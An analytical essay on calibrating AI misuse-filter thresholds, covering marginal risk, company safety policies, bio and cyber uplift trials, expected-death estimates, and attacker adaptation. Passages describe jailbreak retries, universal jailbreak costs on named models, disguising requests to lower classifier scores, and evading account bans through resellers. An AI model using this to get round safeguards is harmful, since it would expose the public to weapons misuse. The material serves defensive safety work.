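| Studying malware | 2 times | 10 times | 0.5% |

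The strictest and loosest thresholds differ by a factor of 50. A developer that used one threshold for all computer security would be either much too lenient about ransomware or much too strict about malware research.

The same holds across whole subjects. If a model has improved at programming but not at laboratory work, there is no reason to change the biology filter, even if the model's average test scores have risen. OpenAI's governance framework keeps separate risk tiers for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, so a model can move up a tier in one area without moving up in the others.

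Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined how much risk models that anyone can download add beyond closed models and older technology, and found that it differed greatly by type of misuse. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They considered the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The new models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and the researchers saw no good way to stop people using models that were already public.

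Their conclusion about software flaws is outdated. They openly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By September 2026, OpenAI was restricting Astra because it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human guidance. A developer that loosens a filter because marginal risk is low should therefore state what would change that decision and reassess the risk whenever a stronger model appears.

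### Can every developer point to the others?

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainty. They found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left some of this out. They also acknowledged that their method cannot weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks. For a filter, a developer can use the ratio of B to H to make that comparison, as long as both are measured from the same baseline.

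Critics worry about what happens when every developer reasons like this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Marginal risk is BS*, calls the idea an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares such developers to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Few people would excuse the laboratory just because other laboratories were equally careless.

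One commenter replied that only three to ten companies build the most advanced models, so each company's marginal risk should be at least a third to a tenth of the total. Another comment on the post gave the example of three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The arithmetic supports the critics. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and it would be 96% without one of the developers. Each can therefore truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The three reported risks add up to only 9.6 percentage points, even though disaster is almost certain.

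*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this reasoning could erode safety standards. One is a race to the bottom, in which a single careless company gives all the others a reason to relax. In the example above, a developer facing a lax rival would move its threshold from 0.02% to 0.4%. The rival could then cite that change to justify its own laxity, and attackers would get what they wanted from either company.

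This argument for relaxing the threshold is much weaker if harmless users can also switch to a rival. The 0.4% threshold comes from the top right cell of the earlier table, where attackers can switch and harmless users apparently can't. If both can switch equally easily, the developer has no reason to move from 0.02%, however lax its rival is. Developers may still race to relax their thresholds for commercial reasons, and doing so can still be partly justified where attackers switch more easily than harmless users.

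The other danger is that harm builds up gradually across releases. If each of ten releases increases the harm that the best available model can do by a quarter, no single release looks alarming, but that harm grows about ninefold. A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warns that a baseline that includes existing AI models can make each new model look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use. Counting the benefits properly doesn't solve this problem, because the rule finds the best threshold for one developer given what everyone else has already released. It can't show whether everyone should have been stricter.

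A developer may also be wrong about how much help the rival gives. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, and know even less about a competitor's safeguards. Attackers may not have heard of the more permissive model, or may find it hard to use. They may also combine two models with different strengths and achieve more than they could with either alone, in which case the rival's existence would increase the harm from answering a request.

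Small errors in this estimate matter most when relaxing the threshold looks most attractive. Suppose harmless users can't switch, so B stays at 2. If the rival supplies 90% of the harmful help, the best threshold is 0.2%. At 95% it is 0.4%, and at 99% it is about 2%. Nobody can currently tell which of these three cases applies to biological weapons. The rival might also appear to supply 95% when its effective share is only 50%, because most attackers don't know about it. The developer would then choose a threshold of 0.4% when the best one is 0.04%.

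Supporters of the marginal approach can answer that ignoring every rival and every new tool also does harm. A developer that did so would keep treating Log4Shell as a secret, and its strict filter would slow down security teams while attackers used something else. Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

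Much of the disagreement goes away if the baseline depends on who is making the decision. A company choosing its own threshold can't control its rivals, so it has to consider how much harm its answers add in a world where those rivals exist. A government that sets a rule for all companies, or a group of companies making an agreement, can change what the rivals do, so it should measure a model's harm against what people could do before such models existed. Otherwise one company's laxity would justify the next one's. Williams and colleagues give the legal parallel of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

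### What safety policies allow

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. Meta's February 2025 policy goes furthest, placing a model at the critical level only if a disaster "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither model would reach that level.

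OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The requirement to remain more protective stops two companies from undercutting each other, since each would have to stay stricter than the other, but a careless third company could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

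OpenAI still used that policy in 2026 alongside its newer governance framework, which has a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. The framework's middle tier compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. The company can therefore recognise a model as dangerous even if every competitor sells something similar. It can then take competitors into account when it decides how strong the safeguards should be, without losing track of the total risk, which a moving baseline alone would hide.

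In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the safety protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues found that the September revision had removed this line. The revision still allowed weaker protection against theft for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. Its May 2025 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little risk. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone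 because it fears the least careful developers would then set the pace. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small.

In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wrote that the industry's safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds. It also urged Anthropic to reverse part of its rewrite.

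The new policy is firmer than the old one on classifiers, though. Anthropic plans to keep its chemical and biological classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its competitors do. This sets a minimum level of protection against jailbreaks, but it doesn't fix the threshold, which Anthropic could still raise if it trained a better classifier.

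## How large are the harms of a miss and the losses from a false alarm?

To use this rule, a developer has to estimate H and B numerically. No experiment can measure H directly, because that would mean helping people carry out attacks. Researchers instead measure how much a model helps with a safe task that resembles part of an attack, then estimate the damage that such help would cause.

The usual experiment is a human uplift trial. Researchers give people such a task, let some of them use an AI model, and restrict the rest to ordinary tools like a search engine. If they assign people to the two groups at random, the difference in results is an estimate of how much the model helps.

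### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to carry out the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off.

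In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

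Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

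In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, used the participants' chat logs and notebooks to explain the trial's result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Their explanation differs from that of the many people who took the trial as evidence that biology depends on hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right DNA for one task and that 12 of them succeeded. The new analysis found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right DNA and the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on step was 41% instead of 21%.

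The models' bad advice explains part of the disappointing result, although some of the 27 who used the wrong DNA would no doubt have failed in the lab anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a developer shouldn't use the 2025 trial to estimate H for a current model.

### Trials on paper and on screen

AI makes a much larger difference when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

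Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The written tests had only ten participants in total, who switched between working with and without AI.

On one set of virology problems, people with AI did no better than people without it, scoring 0.53 versus 0.58. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for those problems, and they suspect that much of AI's usual benefit came from finding the right source. If so, H for a missed request could be small when an attacker already knows which papers to read and large when he doesn't.

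*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger trial by Amazon, in which 527 people with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one, and concluded that it gave "material uplift" only for radiological weapons. Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter before release, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

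A developer can't conclude from this trial that H for biology is low. The threshold rule depends on how many times larger the harm becomes, but the trial counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Specialists put the average chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%. If the chance without AI had been 1%, the model would have multiplied the expected harm by 2.6, yet the increase would have been far below the required 10 points. The specialists' figures are also guesses, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

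### Expert ratings of a 2026 model

For newer models, much of the evidence is expert opinion. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safeguards) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, then rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer).

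The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. Nobody has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. The reviewers also found scale errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. This is a reason to expect less uplift for novices than the model's knowledge alone would suggest.

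A developer can't turn these ratings into a value for H. The scale only ranks levels of help, so a 2 needn't mean twice as much harm as a 1, and three chemists who used the same model gave it ratings that spanned most of the scale. Experts have also predicted uplift badly. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median virologist expected 40% of the AI group in the 2025 laboratory trial to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%.

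*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the system card, argues that tests for the most advanced biological abilities have become "largely vibe checks", partly because models have reached the top of the formal tests. On a test of virology questions with images, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. An even higher score would reveal little about whether a novice could do more damage.

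### From uplift to expected deaths

Analysts convert uplift into harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by the chance that one succeeds and the damage if it does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides an attack into stages, each with its own probability of success once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If AI doubles the chance of passing one stage and nothing else changes, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The paper leaves the number of attacks and the damage blank for biology.

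In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated every number needed to calculate the risk of one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti compared today's risk with the risk if a hypothetical AI model enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and write a satisfactory attack plan. The estimates assume that the model's developer has added no safeguards.

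| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 150,000 laboratory biology PhDs able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Share of 20 million science and engineering graduates able to | 1% | 11% |
| Share of 200 million other people able to | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to, after allowing for practical obstacles and arrests | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| PhDs who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
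| Graduates who would try | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others who would try | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if one happens | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The totals are medians from simulations that varied every input, so they don't equal what you get by multiplying the figures above them. The model adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, a figure he took from the US emergency management agency, which puts the loss at about $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion.

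The increase depends on two inputs rising together. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to attack rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below about 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. The model's effect therefore depends heavily on whether people become more willing to attempt an attack when they learn that it has become easier.

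Righetti attributes the width of the range mainly to uncertainty about how many biology PhDs would want to cause an epidemic, and about the small chance of an epidemic far deadlier than most. An uplift trial measures neither, so even a very large one would leave most of this uncertainty.

None of the trials above has settled whether real models have reached the level in Righetti's scenario. In the laboratory trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but the top of the confidence interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, an increase of more than ten points. The trial also used a different virus, and its models were slightly older than any that a developer would release now. Anthropic can't say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could help novices to this extent, and applies safeguards as though it could.

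Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates and gave their own. Their combined median was 2,000 expected deaths a year without the model and 8,000 with it, which is reasonably close to his estimate. The specialists' median alone went from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase of only 2,000 deaths, or a sixth of Righetti's figure. All the reviewers had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence and the specialists' disagreement is more notable.

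Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance that, in 2028, people would cause an outbreak, whether deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. If each outbreak killed only 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 expected deaths. With Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would mean 10,000, close to his own estimate. But the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

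The threshold rule uses an average loss, but Righetti's headline number is a median. The average is much higher than the median when a few simulations produce enormous losses. If his results roughly follow a lognormal curve, a common assumption for quantities that range this widely, a median of 14,000 deaths and a range of 1,200 to 305,000 imply an average of around 60,000, so using the median would set the threshold about four times too high.

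### Cyberattacks

Researchers have more data for cyberattacks, because criminals carry them out all the time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They used threat reports and past cases to estimate the losses when attackers use little or no AI. For one type of attack, nine security specialists then estimated how each of the four inputs would change if AI reached certain scores on hacking tests. The specialists discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other types, the researchers used AI models in place of the specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

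In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. No single input was the main cause in every risk model. AI sometimes brought in more attackers or attempts, and sometimes made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. The specialists disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success. Their estimates also spread further apart as the tests got harder, so this method is less precise for the AI models whose thresholds matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

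Human studies of AI-assisted hacking can't yet narrow these estimates much. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest, and ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The study is useful for learning how people work with AI, but it wasn't designed to isolate how much AI improves their performance. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one newcomer, already a skilled IT professional, with past contest results. It suggests that AI helped the newcomer plan at an early stage, but a study of one person can't provide an estimate of the average effect.

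Cyber misuse can do very large harm without any catastrophe. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the cost is $300 billion, a model that increases it by 1% adds $3 billion of damage a year, spread over so many victims that no single incident stands out.

### What a blocked answer costs

Uplift trials are also evidence about the loss from a false alarm, because a model that helps a novice grow human cells helps an honest student do the same.

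Anthropic's system card describes an exercise that is more informative about B than about H. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops against an engineered fungus. Two teams had experts in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them apart from the general teams, one of which beat an expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much it added. But if the participants are roughly right, blocking a biologist's legitimate project can waste days of skilled work.

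Most false alarms do far less harm, especially when the user gets an answer from a weaker model. Blocked biology questions on Fable 5 go to Opus 5, which scored 0.55 on the virology test, compared with 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. For questions like those on the test, honest users lose very little by getting Opus 5, but so do attackers, which means the block also prevents little harm. The fallback may matter more for other biology work, since Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5.

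Developers tend to report how often a filter blocks, but the calculation also needs how much is lost with each block. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%, nearly all those it removed were probably false alarms, because harmful requests are so rare. But the percentage doesn't show how many fallbacks remain, and a count of them would give a student's question about symptoms the same weight as a chemist's abandoned project. After the update, questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that researchers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

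A developer could measure B much better than this. When a looser classifier is ready to release, the developer could give it to a random half of users for two weeks and compare how often people in each half finished their task, rephrased the question, gave up or cancelled their subscription. The developer would be loosening the classifier anyway, so the experiment would expose nobody to extra risk.

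Even a good experiment of this kind would miss some losses. Suppose a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and strict filters delay it by one month. The delay would lead to about 830 deaths, a loss of $7.3 billion at the value per life Righetti used. Spread over a billion biology requests, that adds about $7 to the average loss from a false alarm, and this loss wouldn't appear in any record of blocked requests or cancelled subscriptions.

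### Frequent losses and rare ones

The losses from false alarms are small, common and easy to observe, except for delayed discoveries. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly blocked about 5,000 of 10 million requests. Chance would rarely change that count by more than 3%, and a few people could check a random sample of blocked requests in a day to see what share was harmless. A developer that loosens the filter soon finds out how much its users have gained.

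Catastrophic misses are so rare that they give developers almost no feedback on their filters. On Righetti's figures, the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year without the dangerous model and 1.05% with it. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% without the model and 90% with it. Such a decade would therefore be only about 1.1 times as likely if the model were harmless as if it were adding thousands of expected deaths a year. A developer that took it as proof that its filter was too strict would be seriously mistaken.

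Feedback pushes developers towards looser filters, because blocked users complain within hours and can show the harmless question they asked, while nobody can identify the people a strict filter saved. Developers also face pressure towards stricter filters, because a single famous attack could damage a company far more than years of mild user annoyance. Neither pressure depends on the actual ratio of B to H.

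The two losses are also hard to express in the same unit. Pricing a death at $8.75 million makes comparison possible, but people may reasonably object to trading a small chance of a pandemic against many slightly worse answers. Someone who refuses ever to make that trade has, in effect, set H so high that the filter should block everything in the subject, which most people who reject the calculation don't want either.

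### The thresholds these estimates imply

Righetti's figures are for harm per year, but the threshold rule uses harm per missed request. We can convert one to the other by dividing the annual harm by the number of harmful requests that an unfiltered model would answer in a year. Nobody has published a reliable count, so we assume 100,000. A harm of $100 billion a year then averages $1 million per miss.

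The table also assumes a loss from each false alarm of 10 cents for a student who gets a slightly worse answer, $5 for a professional who loses a few minutes and $500 for a researcher who loses a day.

| Annual harm | False alarm costs $0.10 | False alarm costs $5 | False alarm costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.00001% | 0.0005% | 0.05% |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001% | 0.00005% | 0.005% |

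The highest threshold is 500,000 times the lowest. Righetti's range for the harm of a miss accounts for a factor of 100. The assumed losses from a false alarm account for the other factor of 5,000, though much of that variation reflects real differences between users. With a $5 loss, the cost ratio B/H runs from one in 20,000 to one in 2 million. The 0.1% threshold in the earlier examples would be too high in eight of the nine cells.

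These figures apply only to a model as helpful to attackers as the one in Righetti's scenario, and they cover only one type of attack. They also divide its harm equally among all harmful requests, although an attacker probably needs many answers and most people who ask for one never attack anyone. If an unfiltered model answered a million harmful requests a year instead of 100,000, every threshold would rise about tenfold.

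Fortunately, a developer doesn't need to know the number of harmful requests to decide which scores to block. Let A be the annual harm from an unfiltered model, T the number of requests it receives in the subject each year and N the number of those that are harmful. Then H = A/N and the base rate is N/T. The likelihood-ratio cutoff, which is close to B/(πH) when the base rate π is tiny, becomes

B / ((N/T) × (A/N)) = BT/A

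N cancels out, so the cutoff is the loss from blocking every harmless request for a year divided by the harm from answering every harmful request that year.

Suppose a model receives a billion biology requests a year and each false alarm costs $5, so blocking every request would cost $5 billion. If answering every request would do $100 billion of harm, the cutoff is 0.05 ($5 billion divided by $100 billion). The developer should then answer a request only if its score is at least 20 times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones. That minimum ratio would be 2 if the harm were $10 billion and 200 if it were $1 trillion.

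With a good classifier, a question about photosynthesis could probably pass even the strictest of these cutoffs, because almost nobody planning an attack would ask it. A request to alter a virus might fail even the loosest one. The hundredfold uncertainty about harm wouldn't change the decision for requests like these. It matters for the requests in between, such as a routine question about growing a common virus, which the developer should answer if the harm is $10 billion and block if it is $1 trillion.

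## What changes when attackers adapt to the filter?

The calculations so far treat each harmful request as a separate event. But an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, so one attempt may eventually get through even if the filter blocks nearly all of them.

Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests on a fixed test set, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of getting through on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

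1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of harmful attempts, independently of one another, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account at the fifth block, the chance is only about 5%. To get the same 5% against 300 attempts with the filter alone, the developer would have to cut the miss rate to about 0.017%, an almost sixtyfold reduction.

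Retries also reduce the benefit of a slightly stricter threshold. By the earlier formula, halving the miss rate halves the harm from misses. But if an attacker makes 300 attempts, halving the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces their chance of success only from 95% to 78%. With five attempts, it reduces the chance from 4.9% to 2.5%, which is nearly the full benefit.

### Where independence fails

Attackers differ in skill. If one in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the others have none, the average is 1%, but only a tenth of attackers will get through, even after 300 attempts each. Rewording a blocked question may also barely change its classifier score, in which case the new version will probably be blocked too. In both cases, treating every attempt as an independent 1% chance overstates how likely an attacker is to get through.

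Treating attempts as independent understates the danger when attackers learn. They can use each block to work out what the filter detects, and a technique that works once will often work again. If attempts were independent, an attack that required 20 answers would take about 2,000 attempts. Someone who already had a universal jailbreak might need only about 20, and could share the jailbreak with others. A fixed test set can't measure this, because its requests don't change in response to the filter.

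Adding a second filter helps less if attackers find a disguise that fools both. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, but up to 1% if they missed the same attacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, raises this concern about probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes need little computing power, but defences that rely on the same activity can fail together.

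*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures how much it costs an attacker to find a jailbreak, rather than a miss rate. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every subject tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

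### Account closures depend on the threshold

A developer can't add a rule for closing accounts without reconsidering its filter's threshold, because the filter blocks honest users too. Suppose a biologist asks 40 legitimate questions a month. A strict filter blocks 5% of these questions and misses 1% of an attacker's attempts, while a looser one blocks 1% and misses 2%. The table is based on these invented rates and the assumption that all attempts are independent.

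| Filter | Account closes at | Honest biologists who lose their account each month | Attackers who get an answer before closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 blocks | about 1 in 20 | 4.9% |
| Strict | 10 blocks | about 1 in 50,000 | 9.6% |
| Looser | 5 blocks | about 1 in 20,000 | 9.6% |

No developer could close the accounts of one honest biologist in 20 every month. If a developer keeps the strict filter but allows ten blocks before closing an account, attackers do as well as they would against the looser filter with a limit of five. The strict filter then blocks five times as many honest questions without stopping any more attackers. If the developer closed no accounts at all, the strict filter would be far worse, because an attacker could make the 300 attempts.

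Honest users' blocks aren't independent either. A virologist whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to block could be blocked five times in a morning. A developer therefore needs to use monitoring to check what an account has been doing before closing it.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic uses after the model has replied. Following a short instruction, the model assesses the conversation it has just had, including how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, with a false alarm rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. The percentages measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't include misuse that both systems missed. A check like this comes too late to stop the first harmful answer,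 but if an attack requires 20 answers, it may prevent most of them.

Closing an account achieves little if the attacker can easily buy another, which is why Gleave considers bans weak. He says everyone he knows in China has an Anthropic account because resellers supply them, even though Anthropic has moved to block accounts based there. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer closes an account at its fifth block, an attacker would use about 20 accounts on average before getting an answer. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If the developer kept a $100 deposit whenever it closed an account, those 20 accounts would cost about $2,000. The deposit would also deter some students.

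*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models how detection and punishment combine. In its example, an applicant can honestly earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is lower than the cost of honesty. With a 40% chance, it rises to 1.0, which is higher.

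Only the product of the detection rate and the penalty affects the applicant's choice, so a developer could deter the same people with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and harsh ones. But checks sometimes lead to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of these accusations prefers harsh penalties and a low detection rate, while a planner who counts everyone's welfare prefers mild penalties and a high detection rate. An AI developer that closes accounts automatically and rarely hears appeals has the same incentive as that firm. This model of deterrence applies better to ordinary misuse than to mass murder, since someone willing to cause an epidemic may not care about losing an account.

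The threshold, monitoring and account rules therefore have to be set together. But according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, today's evaluations focus largely on safeguards around the model itself and don't fully address access controls or monitoring after release.

### Why disguise calls for a safety margin

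Strategic classification is the theory of classifying people who respond to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier. "Contestant", who knows how it works, can give up points to change the input before Jury classifies it. Jury scores well only by classifying the original input correctly. Contestant gets 1 point for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it will give up anything less than 2 points to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

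Suppose an answer is worth 2 to an attacker, who loses 1 of that value for every 0.1 by which disguising the request lowers its score, perhaps because a vaguer question gets a less useful answer. The attacker will then lower the score by up to 0.2. To stop every request whose undisguised score is above 0.7, the developer has to set the threshold at 0.5, which also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap between the two scores is the filter's safety margin, and it should be as wide as the largest shift in score that attackers would still find worthwhile.

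This gives the developer another reason to tighten the filter as models become more capable. If a new model doubles what an attacker gains from an answer, the attacker will spend up to 4 and can lower the score by 0.4. The threshold then has to fall to 0.3 to stop the same requests, even if the classifier hasn't changed. The developer still has to weigh this against the benefit lost by harmless users whose requests the lower threshold would block.

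Keeping the classifier secret is a poor substitute for a margin. Hardt and colleagues point out that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out how a classifier behaves from its decisions. They tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers would lose by changing their messages. The approach outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate was wrong.

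Anthropic uses its safety margin in much the same way. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from two more serious kinds. Minor jailbreaks reach only requests inside the margin or sometimes ambiguous ones. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a seriously harmful request scores 0.9 and a routine security check scores 0.6. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 gets the routine check through, but the harmful request still scores 0.7 and is blocked. With a threshold of 0.8, the same disguise would let the harmful request through. Anthropic considered the bypass reported in June 2026 a minor jailbreak.

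A margin can't stop an attacker who disguises a harmful request as a question about cooking, because no usable threshold would catch it. A count of jailbreaks is also misleading on its own, because a filter with a wide margin may have many reported bypasses, most of which give attackers nothing they want.

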